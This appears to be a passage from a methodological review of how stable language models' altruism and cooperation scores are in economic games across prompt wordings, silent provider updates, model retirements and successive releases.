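Some researchers conclude from such results that models have no altruism to measure. They argue that a disposition should make choices predictable however the same choice is described. If "BTC" and "Bitcoin" lead to different gifts, the score describes the model and prompt together rather than the model alone. Cook and colleagues cite *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, among the works that question whether models have stable preferences. Ma comes close to this position because he found that the effects of personas and prompts followed no clear pattern across models.

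On the opposing view, the effects of wording are ordinary measurement error, which averaging reduces. Einwiller and colleagues took this approach by writing ten wordings, although they still call prompt sensitivity a persistent challenge. Cook and colleagues also believe that models have structured preferences, partly because offers barely depended on the size of the pot.

The error view fits the steadier models well. Scores for OLMo 2 and Mistral v0.3 changed by no more than about three points between the first and third person, and Claude 3 Haiku's barely changed. The view also fits shifts in both directions, such as Phi 4 giving less in the third person and the Mistral Small models giving more. Averaging over wordings would partly cancel these shifts if they differ from one wording to the next.

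Averaging across wordings works less well when a model's answers jump between amounts. Ma found that most of his models' gifts were either nothing or half, with few in between. If a model gives half under five wordings and nothing under the other five, its average gift is 25 percent, an amount it never gives. Sceptics can argue with some justification that such an average reflects the researcher's choice of wordings.

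But a small change in the underlying preference can cause a large jump in offers. In the formula above, offers below one half are worth 1 − α + (2α − 1)p. This value rises with p when α is above 0.5, so the best offer is half, and falls with p when α is below 0.5, so the best offer is nothing. A model with an α of 0.52 gives half, but a change of wording that lowers α to 0.48 makes it give nothing. Under repeated changes of this size, its answers would look erratic, while a model with an α of 1.5 would keep giving half.

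If this account is right, an average over wordings is still informative, because models with higher weights will fall below the threshold less often. The account is tentative, however, because the formula doesn't explain why a currency's name should change α, and the same data would also fit a model with no fixed weight.

An average score also holds only for a defined set of wordings. Ten sentences from one research group in Passau may resemble one another more than they resemble the formal instructions that Polachek and colleagues copied from a field experiment. Those instructions are not equivalent to the Passau prompts because they advise offering the minimum, but even two laboratories using neutral prompts could get different averages because their writing styles differ.

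Much of the evidence cited for instability comes from masks, the adviser version, personas and long system prompts, all of which gave the models something new to respond to. The large shifts they caused do not refute parallel-forms reliability, which concerns equivalent versions of a test. The few tests of truly equivalent changes are the ten Passau wordings, the two names for Bitcoin, the placement of a persona, and a repeated sentence in a different game. In each case, some models hardly changed and at least one shifted noticeably. Whether wording is removable error therefore has to be judged separately for each model, and it looks much less removable for Gemini 2.0 Flash than for Claude 3 Haiku.

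A researcher could also use the ten wordings to test the dispute directly, by dividing them at random into two sets of five, averaging each model's giving within each set, and correlating the two averages across models. If wording mostly adds error to a stable level of giving, the two sets should rank the models similarly, and each model's two averages should move closer together as more wordings are added. If giving depends wholly on the prompt, the averages should be almost uncorrelated. Eight models that mostly give half would be too few and too similar to settle the dispute, so the test needs a larger sample that includes models such as Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1, which have given almost nothing in other versions of the game.

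## The same model name tested again days or months later

A retest after days or months reflects any changes the provider has made, as well as sampling noise. The closest evidence on giving comes from Wu and Xiao's donation game, where the jump mentioned earlier, from roughly 0.6 to 0.93, happened within days under the same model identifier.

### A giving rate that moved within days

The prompt puts the model in round 3 of a five-round exchange. The model can keep one credit or transfer it to a partner, who then receives three. The partner faces the same choice. The rate that changed is the baseline, measured when the model has no information about its partner.

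This test does not isolate altruism, because the prompt tells the model to finish with as many credits as possible and mentions that participants may pass on notes about their partners' choices. A model may therefore give to protect its reputation or to get something in return. A higher giving rate could reflect a change in how the model evaluates this strategy, with no change in its generosity.

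Wu and Xiao do not name the model when they report the jump, but two models in their supplement fit the lower figure. Claude Sonnet 5, tested between 13 and 20 July 2026, gave 43 times in 72 decisions across three baseline batches, a rate of 0.60. DeepSeek v4-flash with reasoning on, tested between 19 and 22 July, gave 45 times in 72 decisions, also across three baseline batches. The higher figure must come from a batch of another size or from several batches combined, because in their usual batch of 24 decisions, 22 gifts would be a rate of 0.92 and 23 would be 0.96.

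### Telling drift from noise

Suppose that both rates came from about 24 decisions. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 24 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 24) = 0.113

The difference of 0.33 is about 2.9 standard errors. If the model had not changed, a gap that large would occur about once in 300 comparisons. But this approximation understates the probability for small batches with rates near 1. For the nearest possible counts, 14 and 22 gifts out of 24, an exact test gives a probability of 0.017, or about one in 60.

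Even that figure assumes that the researcher planned this one comparison. Someone who compares 20 pairs of batches from an unchanged model has about a 7 percent chance of finding at least one gap of 2.9 standard errors or more. Using the exact probability of 0.017 for each pair raises that chance to 29 percent. Wu and Xiao made about 6,600 calls, enough for about 275 batches of 24. Most of these tested different prompts, but the researchers still had many chances to notice an unusual result.

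This is less of a concern because the baseline was the reference for their other conditions, which made it an obvious place to look. Also, if both rates came from pooled batches of 72 decisions, the difference would be about 5 standard errors, which no realistic amount of searching could explain. They released a record of every decision, so other researchers can check the counts.

When there are more than two batches, it is better to check whether they all vary more than expected from sampling alone, because comparing only the highest and lowest ignores the rest. The table below applies this check to the supplement's baseline batches of 24 decisions.

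| Model | Batches | Range of giving rates | Standard deviation between batches | Expected from sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 0.50 to 0.83 | 12 points | 9 points |
| DeepSeek v4-flash, reasoning on | 11 | 0.46 to 0.92 | 14 points | 9 points |

An unchanged model would show as much variation as Sonnet 5 about 13 percent of the time, so these eight batches are no evidence of drift. The probability for DeepSeek is below 1 percent. Something other than sampling probably affected its baseline within four days, but it may not have been an update. The stated number of participants in the exchange varied between batches, and the models may have responded to that difference.

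The jump could also have come from how the researchers accessed the models. Wu and Xiao used DeepSeek through its API but Sonnet 5 through its vendor's command-line agent, a tool for giving a model tasks from a terminal. Such tools usually put their own instructions before the user's message, and the vendor can revise these without changing the model's name. The usage logs also list a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as an auxiliary process, so the tool did more than pass one prompt to one model. The researchers list the models' names and dates but not the tool's version. If the jump occurred in Sonnet 5, a change in the tool's instructions could explain it as well as a change in the model could.

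### Directions were steadier than levels

The main differences between conditions changed less on retesting than baseline giving did. Models gave far less when a note said that the current partner had kept a credit in an earlier round. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in all 24 baseline decisions and in none of the 24 with such a note. The same note about a third person made no difference. Wu and Xiao found this pattern in five of six model configurations, and it persisted when they repeated the test on later snapshots.

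They conclude that the direction of an effect can be more reproducible than a rate, and they report every rate with the model's identity and run date. Similarly, among the villagers in Paraguay, the rules of the dictator game had the same effect in both years even though average giving fell.

This effect is stable partly because it is large. A contrast of 100 percentage points will keep its direction even if the baseline drifts by 30. But if a model gives friends only four points more than strangers, a small drift in either condition could reverse the result.

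The direction of some effects also changed. One snapshot's answers shifted strongly when the prompt gave the percentage of participants who had complained about a partner, while another's did not shift. Researchers therefore have to retest the differences between prompt conditions as well as the scores themselves.

### One model after a year

Facchini (2026) recounts in *Auditing a Moving Target* that Chen, Zaharia and Zou queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. Nobody had disclosed when or how the models changed. A later study by Chen, Kirshner and colleagues compared early and late versions of GPT-3.5 on 18 decision biases and found them largely consistent, so some behaviour can evidently change while other behaviour stays the same.

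Facchini's own study covers a longer period, with 248,400 calls over 13 months. Language models played venture capitalists who read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, only the founder's name and university varied. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the others were Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

This experiment measures bias in how a model allocates money, not altruism. The model invests in startups instead of giving money away, and the main result is how much more it invests when the founder attended an elite university. That difference could shrink without any change in how much the model gives in a dictator game.

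Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, only one of them, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under the same identifier. In a retest of that model with byte-identical prompt files, the elite premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, or from roughly 17,000 to 13,000 euros. The average investment fell by 4.7 percent.

This fall is statistically significant if every call counts as a separate observation (p = 0.029 after correction for testing nine effects), but not if each founder name does (p = 0.084 before the correction and 0.585 after it). Each date had 5,400 calls, 150 for each of 36 founder names.

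The call-level analysis tests whether the model's answers to these exact prompts changed, while the name-level analysis tests whether the change would also appear with other founders' names. The call-level result is therefore reasonable evidence that something behind the identifier changed, but weak evidence that the model now gives less weight to elite universities in general.

A joint test of all nine effects showed a difference between the two years even with names as the units of analysis (p = 0.005). Much of this difference seems to come from effects other than the elite premium. For example, an advantage for French names over White American names fell from 0.30 standard deviations to zero. Facchini settled on the hypothesis about change over time only after collecting the data from both years, so this result is exploratory.

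In a third test in October 2026, five weeks after the second, the same GPT-4.1 snapshot had an elite premium of 0.38, a change of only 0.01 from September. The change over the year was about ten times as large, but that ratio is unstable because the five-week change is so small.

Claude Fable 5.1 changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1 did in a year. Its elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations under the same identifier, and the result held when names were the units of analysis. The share of its answers that were exactly 420,000 euros rose from 4.7 to 28.2 percent. The interface returned the same model name both times, so logging that name would not have revealed the change. Facchini retested each model only once and so can't say whether the change was lasting or ordinary variation between runs.

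GPT-5.6 Sol's premium fell from 0.34 to 0.17 over the same five weeks, although the change was not significant when names were the unit of analysis. The premium had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run. A model that varies this much within one run can produce a large difference between two dates without any update, so a single repeat is not enough to show that the model was updated. DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large showed no detectable change.

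Most comparisons across time show little or no movement. One of the five models that Facchini tested under an unchanged identifier changed clearly in five weeks, and the sycophancy study described earlier found a shift in 2 of 41 comparisons after a month. These samples are small and cover different behaviours, so they can't be used to estimate a rate of drift for altruism scores. They suggest that drift affects particular models and prompts instead of moving every score a little.

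Detecting small drifts also takes many runs. By the rule of thumb for comparing two batches, a study needs about 1,600 runs on each date to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.10 standard deviations in the average score. A typical altruism study, with 50 to 150 runs per model, would probably miss a shift that small.

### An effect that vanished in June

The most dramatic reported change was in how GPT-4o judged other models' answers. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026), another model answered tasks using one of 11 strategies, such as working step by step, and GPT-4o compared each answer with a standard one. Winning strategies gained weight, so the answering model used them more often and losing strategies less often.

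Liu measured how far the weights from one type of task carried over to another. A score of zero means the earlier training left no trace in the final weights. In May 2026, eight runs produced scores from 0.74 to 1.74, averaging 1.18. In June, eight more runs of the same procedure with the same dated snapshot all scored exactly zero. Liu concluded that the only plausible explanation was that OpenAI had silently updated the model.

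Sampling noise can't explain such a difference. The procedure chose strategies at random and adjusted a weight after every verdict, so two different training sequences should almost never end with identical weights, even if the judge's preferences have changed. Eight exact zeros would make more sense if the weights never moved because no usable verdicts arrived, for example because the calls failed or the software couldn't read the replies. Something like this may have happened in a separate accuracy test, where Liu excluded a GPT-4o result of exactly zero as a data artifact.

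It is also uncertain whether Liu's requests reached OpenAI's model unchanged, because they went through api2d, a proxy service that can return errors, alter a prompt or send the request to another model. On 27 June, Liu repeated the test through another service, DMXAPI, and the effect returned, with no zeros in ten runs. If OpenAI had removed the effect by updating the snapshot, it would have had to reverse the update within weeks. A fault in api2d or in Liu's software seems at least as likely.

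Liu calls the DMXAPI test an official replication in one passage but says in another that no official replication took place. The results show that a measurement under one model name can change completely within a month, but not that OpenAI caused the change.

The GPT-4o scores measure a judge's preferences, not altruism, but the same kind of error could affect a dictator game. If a program records every unreadable reply as a transfer of zero, a change in reply format will look like sudden selfishness. Researchers can guard against this by keeping the raw replies and counting the unreadable ones separately. They can also send some of the same prompts to a model on their own hardware. If that model's scores move too, the fault is probably in their own software.

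### What can change behind a fixed name

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, list the changes a provider can make without altering the public name. The provider can retrain the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, or quantize them, which means storing them less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run. It can also leave the weights alone and revise the system around them:

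- the default system prompt
- the classifiers that filter unsafe requests and replies
- the routing rules that decide which model answers a request
- the amount of computation the model may use for an answer

Only retraining deliberately alters what a model has learned, but other changes made under the same model name could also move its altruism score. Quantization slightly changes token probabilities, which could tip a choice between two nearly tied amounts. A filter that blocks some replies would change which answers are averaged. A smaller reasoning allowance could cut deliberation short, and a new routing rule could send a short, simple prompt to a cheaper model.

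Facchini found examples in the providers' own material. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can change the same model's output. Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights.

The same name sometimes comes to refer to a different model. According to Google's changelog entry of 8 October 2026, requests for gemini-3.7-flash now go to gemini-3.8-flash. Abraham and Bucknall describe how DeepSeek has kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. A researcher who repeats a dictator game under the same name after such a change is comparing two releases, perhaps without knowing it.

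### What providers disclose

Google publicly disclosed its redirect and Anthropic its new filter, but a researcher has to know where to look. Google listed the redirect in a changelog, and there was no sign of it in the model's replies.

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies on how well they disclose changes after a model's launch. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only five documented identifiers that users can pin to a fixed snapshot. Only two published a central list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to. None gave outsiders enough information to verify that the model being served was the one described in its safety documents. One rater assigned the scores, and a co-author then audited the evidence.

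Pinning a snapshot gives only limited protection against change. Facchini found that only Anthropic promises without restriction that a pinned name will keep referring to the same model, but its promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings.

None of the contracts Facchini reviewed guarantees that a particular model will stay stable or that the provider will announce changes to it. A researcher who suspects an unannounced change may therefore have only the model's behaviour as evidence. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the terms of six of the nine companies also restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage outside testing.

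### Retirement ends the series

Retests of a closed model end when its provider retires it. Facchini's first test used four models. By June 2026, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, had withdrawn DeepSeek V3.1 from the service Facchini used. OpenAI has scheduled the GPT-4.1 snapshot for shutdown on 14 January 2027, 21 months after its release.

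The table below gives the notice periods that Facchini found on the companies' pages on 29 October 2026, with a recent case for each.

| Company | Stated notice | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; about 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4.1 snapshot: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months for generally available models; otherwise 1 month | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
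| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: no retirement before 1 September 2027 |
| Google | None for stable models; 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek V3.1: removed on 14 May 2026 |

The companies can edit their policy pages at any time, so the stated notice periods are not guarantees. OpenAI and Mistral both gave three months' notice where their policies specified six. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case.

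In three months, a researcher can repeat a dictator game every week and measure how much the score varies between days, but cannot learn whether the score would hold for a year. A year-long study has to start soon after the model's release. Retests of people have covered four years, but GPT-4.1 will have been available for less than half that time.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models for as long as the company exists, but researchers can't retest a model that the company stores and does not serve. If a model's weights are public, a researcher can download them, keep the weights, software and settings fixed, and run the same test years later. DeepSeek V3.1 has public weights, so its removal by one host need not end a series of tests on it. But the scores would describe the downloaded copy, not whatever model DeepSeek's own service provides under a familiar name.

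## Successive releases of the same model family

When a provider retires a model, its users usually move to the next release in the family. Anyone who relied on the old model's altruism score will want to know how well it applies to the new release.

Altruism scores can be stable across releases in three ways, and any one can hold without the others. The average level of giving might stay the same, for example at about 46 percent. The ranking might hold, with one developer's models remaining more generous than another's even though all the scores have changed. Or the models might keep responding in the same way to a change in the game, for example by giving more to friends than to strangers.

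### Dictator giving from GPT-3.5 onward

The most direct comparison is between two snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Comportamiento altruista de la inteligencia artificial generativa* ("Altruistic behaviour of generative artificial intelligence"), Torres-Carballo, Sandoval-Sánchez and Martínez-Rojas (2026) repeated the dictator game that Brookins and DeBacker had given to the March 2023 snapshot. They kept the prompt, which offers 10 euros to divide with a stranger, and the system prompt, which casts the model as an undergraduate student. In September 2024 they ran the game 500 times on the January 2024 snapshot, at the default temperature of 1.

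The newer snapshot chose an even split in only 11 percent of runs, compared with about 70 percent for the older one. Its most common answers were 4 euros (273 runs) and 3 euros (135 runs), and it gave 37.2 percent on average. Torres-Carballo and colleagues report no average for the older snapshot, but about 90 percent of its answers were 4 or 5 euros and none was below 2 or above 6, so it must have given roughly 45 to 49 percent. Average giving therefore fell by about 8 to 12 percentage points, less than the drop in even splits suggests. It fell mainly because the most common answer moved from 5 euros to 4.

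Sampling noise can't explain this fall. Single answers from the newer snapshot had a standard deviation of 7.7 points, so the standard error of its mean was only about 0.3 points. The wording is a bigger concern, because the comparison uses a single prompt and GPT-3.5's giving has varied much more across other prompts. Torres-Carballo and colleagues mention an experiment in which GPT-3.5, acting as an adviser, recommended giving 64.4 percent, while under Polachek and colleagues' prompt it gave as little as 6 percent. The two snapshots clearly responded differently to the same prompt, but another neutral wording might have produced a smaller fall, or none.

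Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, used a better design for comparing versions. They ran the same prompts on three snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from March, June and November 2023. Each of their 450 simulated participants combined a role, such as a "selfless philanthropist" or a "ruthless equities trader", with incidental features such as capital letters, the order of the options or the partner's pronoun. On each snapshot, every participant played the dictator game, and the prisoner's dilemma with four kinds of partner, at two temperatures with three repetitions. This produced 32,400 prisoner's dilemma games and 8,100 dictator games, of which 7,865 gave a usable answer.

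The results did not support the prediction that the three snapshots would behave alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each participant played six rounds, cooperation differed significantly between snapshots, but neither temperature nor repetition made a significant difference.

For the dictator game, Phelps and Russell's summary table pools the three snapshots and scores giving from 0 to 1. Participants averaged 0.44 with altruistic roles, 0.38 with cooperative roles, 0.05 with selfish roles and 0.03 with competitive roles. The control group, given only prompts like "You are a helpful assistant", averaged 0.18, far below the 45 to 49 percent that the March 2023 snapshot gave under the earlier prompt. One likely reason is that Phelps and Russell told participants that the object was to earn money for themselves.

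Later releases don't show a common direction. In Polachek and colleagues' 20-rupee dictator game, the altruism level of OpenAI's models rose by 43 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, then hardly changed through GPT-5.1. The level of Google's models rose by 28 points between Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro. These increases may mean only that the newer models were less influenced by the prompt's hint that offering little pays best.

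Cook and colleagues tested two successive releases of Mistral Small, among other models. Version 3.2 gave 5 to 13 points more than version 3.1 in all three presentations of the game. The difference therefore doesn't depend on a single wording, but it comes from only one pair of models.

### Cooperation in seven product lines

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compares far more releases. It tests 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, with 51,906 trials in total, at a temperature of 1 and without a system prompt. Its main measure is a cooperation rate. One figure labels this rate as coming from the prisoner's dilemma, but according to the supplement it is an average over ten games. These include four prisoner's dilemmas, three public-good games, and a game about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded, in which it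 isn't obvious which choice is cooperative.

Affonso reports that cooperation collapsed in OpenAI's models, surged in Google's and stayed high in Anthropic's larger models. The table below groups his results by product line and lists each release next to its predecessor in the same size class. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| Product line | Releases, oldest first | Cooperation rate (%) | Rate if partners cooperated half the time (%) |
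|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 50.3, 38.5, 6.3 | 43, 34, 7 |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 15.1, 1.5 | 20, 2 |
| OpenAI full size | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 | 53.7, 23.0, 48.4 | 37, 18, 35 |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0, 2.5, 3 | 8.3, 28.5, 56.8 | 9, 33, 42 |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3, 3.1 | 56.2, 35.7 | 40, 32 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.5, 4.6 | 69.0, 70.9 | 49, 48 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6 | 70.4, 71.5 | 47, 49 |

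The last column is needed because the models did not all face the same partners. The 16 mostly smaller models played each other, themselves and fixed strategies, with five trials per pairing. The nine larger models played only fixed strategies, with one trial each. In the rounds before Claude Opus 4.6 made a choice, its partner had cooperated 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the smaller models. Most models cooperate far more often after a partner has cooperated, so a model with more cooperative partners gets a higher score.

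Affonso reports separately how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected (chose the selfish option). The simple average of the two rates estimates how often the model would cooperate if its partners cooperated half the time. This estimate is 37 percent for Haiku 4.5 and 47 to 49 percent for the larger Claude models, which reduces the gap between them from about 30 points to about 11. Affonso suggests that the larger gap reflects training that makes more capable models more cooperative.

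This adjustment is probably too large, because some fixed strategies respond to the model's moves. Tit-for-tat, for instance, copies the model's previous move, so a cooperative model gets a cooperative partner. Still, the different partners probably account for a good part of the gap.

The fall in the Mini line and the rise in the Flash line both remain after the adjustment. Each model in these lines also has at least 400 trials under the same design, so these two results are Affonso's best evidence that a developer's models can change greatly between releases.

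He overstates the fall at OpenAI, however. His claim of a 33-fold decline in cooperation compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a model from a smaller size class. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, cooperation fell about eightfold. He also warns that an organisation upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would find that it "defects 33 times more frequently". This is impossible, because GPT-4o Mini already defected in 49.7 percent of its decisions. The rate rose to 93.7 percent with GPT-5 Mini, an increase of about 1.9 times.

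The decline isn't steady across the company's models either. Among the full-size models, GPT-5.3 cooperated much less than GPT-4.1, and GPT-5.4 recovered most of the difference. Affonso calls the decline monotonic, but he gets that sequence by placing GPT-4.1 Nano after GPT-4.1 Mini, though Nano is a smaller model of the same generation, not a later release.

Google's results diverge in a similar way. Affonso cites Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 56.2 percent as confirmation that the increase extends beyond the Flash line, but his sample has no earlier Pro model to compare it with. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 35.7 percent, a fall of about three standard errors, whereas extrapolating from the Flash line would have suggested a rise.

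Anthropic's larger models provide the strongest evidence for a stable level, but the estimates are imprecise because there were so few trials. The difference between Opus 4.5 (71 trials) and Opus 4.6 (72 trials) is 1 point, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −10 to 12 points, so a moderate change in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The nine larger models were supposed to play the same games against the same strategies, but their usable cooperation trials range from 56 to 90, so some were missing more games or partners than others.

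Affonso randomised the option labels and their order, which rules out a preference for a particular letter. He also planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the assigned personality, but did not run these conditions at scale, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 Mini would cooperate as little if the games were described differently.

### A cooperation rate is not a giving share

Even a precise cooperation rate would not measure how much a model gives. In most of Affonso's games, the same players meet for ten rounds and see the full history of play. Cooperating can benefit a player because the partner may cooperate in return. GPT-5 Mini's low score could reflect low generosity, low trust in its partner or a belief that cooperation has no benefit when the game has a known end.

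Two Claude models illustrate how far the measures can diverge. In Polachek and colleagues' 20-rupee dictator game, Sonnet 4.5 gave half and an Opus model gave almost nothing. If that model was Opus 4.5, as their list of identifiers indicates, the two models gave very different amounts despite having nearly identical cooperation rates in Affonso's games (69.0 and 70.4 percent).

Affonso included a dictator game with 100 tokens among his 38 games, but he does not report the share each model gave. He discusses the ultimatum game instead in the fairness category, where the Anthropic models offered 40 to 50 percent. He has published every decision, so other researchers could calculate the dictator results and check whether giving fell along with cooperation in the Mini line.

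### Whether developers keep their places

If Anthropic's models, say, were reliably more generous than OpenAI's, a regulator might not need to know exactly how much each model gives. Affonso argues that developers do differ in this way and calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation. But in his data, the effect of the developer is hard to separate from the effects of model size and the choice of partners.

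Among the twenty of Affonso's models that come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, the developer accounts for 36 percent of the variance in cooperation rates, so most of the variation is between models from the same company. The split between the two designs, one with smaller models and the other with larger ones, accounts for 38 percent. These explanations overlap because Anthropic's four most cooperative models are all in the larger-model design. It is impossible to tell from the data how much of their lead is due to Anthropic and how much to their size or their partners.

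A rank correlation across generations would directly measure whether developers keep their places, but three developers are too few. They can be ordered in only six ways, so the same order would repeat by chance one time in six. A rough calculation is possible for the seven product lines in the table. The correlation between their ranking by latest release and their ranking by the release before it is 0.71. With seven lines, a correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance in a little under 10 percent of cases.

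Even this modest agreement comes mostly from Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet lines, which rank first and second both times. Without them, the correlation over the other five lines is only 0.2. Among those five, the Flash line moved from fifth to first, overtaking OpenAI's Mini line over the full period. GPT-4o Mini was about six times as cooperative as Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini 3 Flash was nine times as cooperative as GPT-5 Mini.

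Model rankings differ in other games. According to Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), Vallinder and Hughes ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, Gemini 1.5 Flash second and GPT-4o last in a donor game, in which players decide how much to give to others. In his own study of four newer models, which used a different game, GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative. He takes this reversal as a sign that the model's generation matters as well as its developer. The change of game could also explain it, since neither study ran both games on both generations.

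### Whether models respond in the same way

A treatment is a deliberate change to the game, such as a different partner, role or recipient. A model's response to the treatment is the difference in its behaviour with and without that change. If the level of behaviour shifts equally in both conditions between releases, the response stays the same.

In Affonso's games, all 17 models in the table cooperated more often after a partner had cooperated than after a partner had defected. The direction of this response was therefore the same across successive releases, but its size varied. The difference grew from 6 to 43 to 83 percentage points in the Flash line, and went from 49 to 57 to 8 in the Mini line.

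The last of these changes results partly from the low level of cooperation. A model that cooperates in 6 percent of decisions can hardly cooperate less after a defection. The same limit applies in dictator games, where a model that gives nothing to friends cannot give less to strangers. When a new release gives nothing, a weak response to who the recipient is may not mean that the model has become indifferent to it.

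The last round of a repeated game is a more informative test than the average cooperation rate, because a player who defects there can't be punished later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 had almost the same average cooperation rate, but in the tenth round Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32 percent of trials and Sonnet 4.6 in 59 percent, a difference of nearly four standard errors.

The opposite happened in the Gemini Pro line. Average cooperation fell by about 20 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their response to the end of the game stayed the same, and neither model ever cooperated in the tenth round.

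Phelps and Russell also found that some behavior stayed stable across the three GPT-3.5 snapshots and some changed. In every snapshot, participants with a selfish role cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma than those with a competitive role, and those with a cooperative role responded to how cooperative their partner was. But the effect of the altruistic role changed. In the two older snapshots, altruistic participants cooperated less when the partner was uncooperative. In the November 2023 snapshot, they cooperated with a probability of at least 0.75 regardless of the partner.

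In the preprint of *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) summarise this as evidence of altruistic behaviour in the later version. The finding probably concerns how well that version plays an altruist. It is not evidence that the model gives more without an assigned role, and an update could easily improve role-playing without changing the default score.

Giving to the user rose by 13 points between the two Mistral Small releases. The gap between giving to a third party and giving to the user was somewhat more stable, changing by 6 points.

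### Successors paired with their predecessors

Zúñiga Bolívar set out to compare Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini with their direct predecessors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then turned them into code. The strategies, not the models themselves, played one another for 1,000 rounds per match.

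Zúñiga Bolívar then used a Moran process to simulate evolution in a population of 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied, and each copy replaces another agent. The simulation ends when all the agents have the same attitude. He ran it 500 times per condition and counted how often each attitude took over. The figures for the two older models come from an earlier study by Willis and colleagues.

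The table gives the percentage of runs in which aggressive agents took over, for strategies that the models wrote from a plain prompt.

| Model | Equal start | Aggressive majority at the start | Equal start, with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 66 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 22 | 14 |

With equal starting numbers and no errors, cooperative agents took over in 49 percent of runs for both Claude models. Zúñiga Bolívar calls the models indistinguishable and concludes that the basic strategic disposition of Anthropic's models is stable across generations. But the simulations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably had only 100 runs per condition, so the true rates could differ by about ten points even though the observed rates match. When aggressive agents started in the majority, they were three times as likely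 to take over with the older model's strategies as with the newer one's, a difference too large to be sampling error.

In both families, the old and new models responded in the same direction. Starting in the majority helped the aggressive agents, and so did random errors that flipped 10 percent of moves. The size of each response differed between old and new models by as much as 32 points.

These results are weak evidence of generosity, because the models wrote each type of strategy on request. If a model writes poor aggressive strategies, cooperative agents win the simulation even if the model has no preference for cooperation. This may have happened with GPT-5.4 Mini, whose aggressive strategies earned an average of 1.05 points per round, compared with 1.81 for GPT-4o's. Two cooperators earn 3 points each. Zúñiga Bolívar describes the result as a stronger cooperative bias, but it could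 instead reflect a weaker ability to write successful aggressive strategies.

### What else changes with the release

A comparison of two releases is easiest to interpret when only the model differs. In most of these studies, something else changed too.

The most common problem in comparing successive releases is that the models differ in size. The OpenAI pair in Zúñiga Bolívar's study consists of GPT-4o, a full-size model, and GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model in its generation, so the comparison mixes the effects of generation and size. Affonso's results suggest how large the effect of size can be. Within the same generation, GPT-4.1 cooperated in 53.7 percent of decisions, GPT-4.1 Mini in 38.5 percent and GPT-4.1 Nano in 15.1 percent.

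Newer releases are also more likely to reason before they answer. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano do this by default, unlike the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but Affonso lists all of them as models without thinking. The collapse in the Mini line therefore coincides with the switch to reasoning by default. When Affonso compared Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on and off, cooperation changed by 2 points or less. This makes reasoning less likely as a general explanation but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's models.

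In the dictator game, the effect of training a model to reason can depend on the prompt's wording. In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, Phi 4 Reasoning, a version of Phi 4 trained to reason, gave the user 18 points less than Phi 4 did, but the two gave almost the same amount to a third party. A researcher who used only one wording would therefore report either a large drop in generosity or no change, depending on the recipient.

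Refusals can also distort comparisons between releases. In Phelps and Russell's dictator game, about 9 percent of answers in the control group were missing because the model refused to play or made an invalid choice, compared with less than 1 percent in the cooperative group. If one release refuses more often than another, their averages cover different sets of prompts, so researchers should compare the two on the prompts that both answered.

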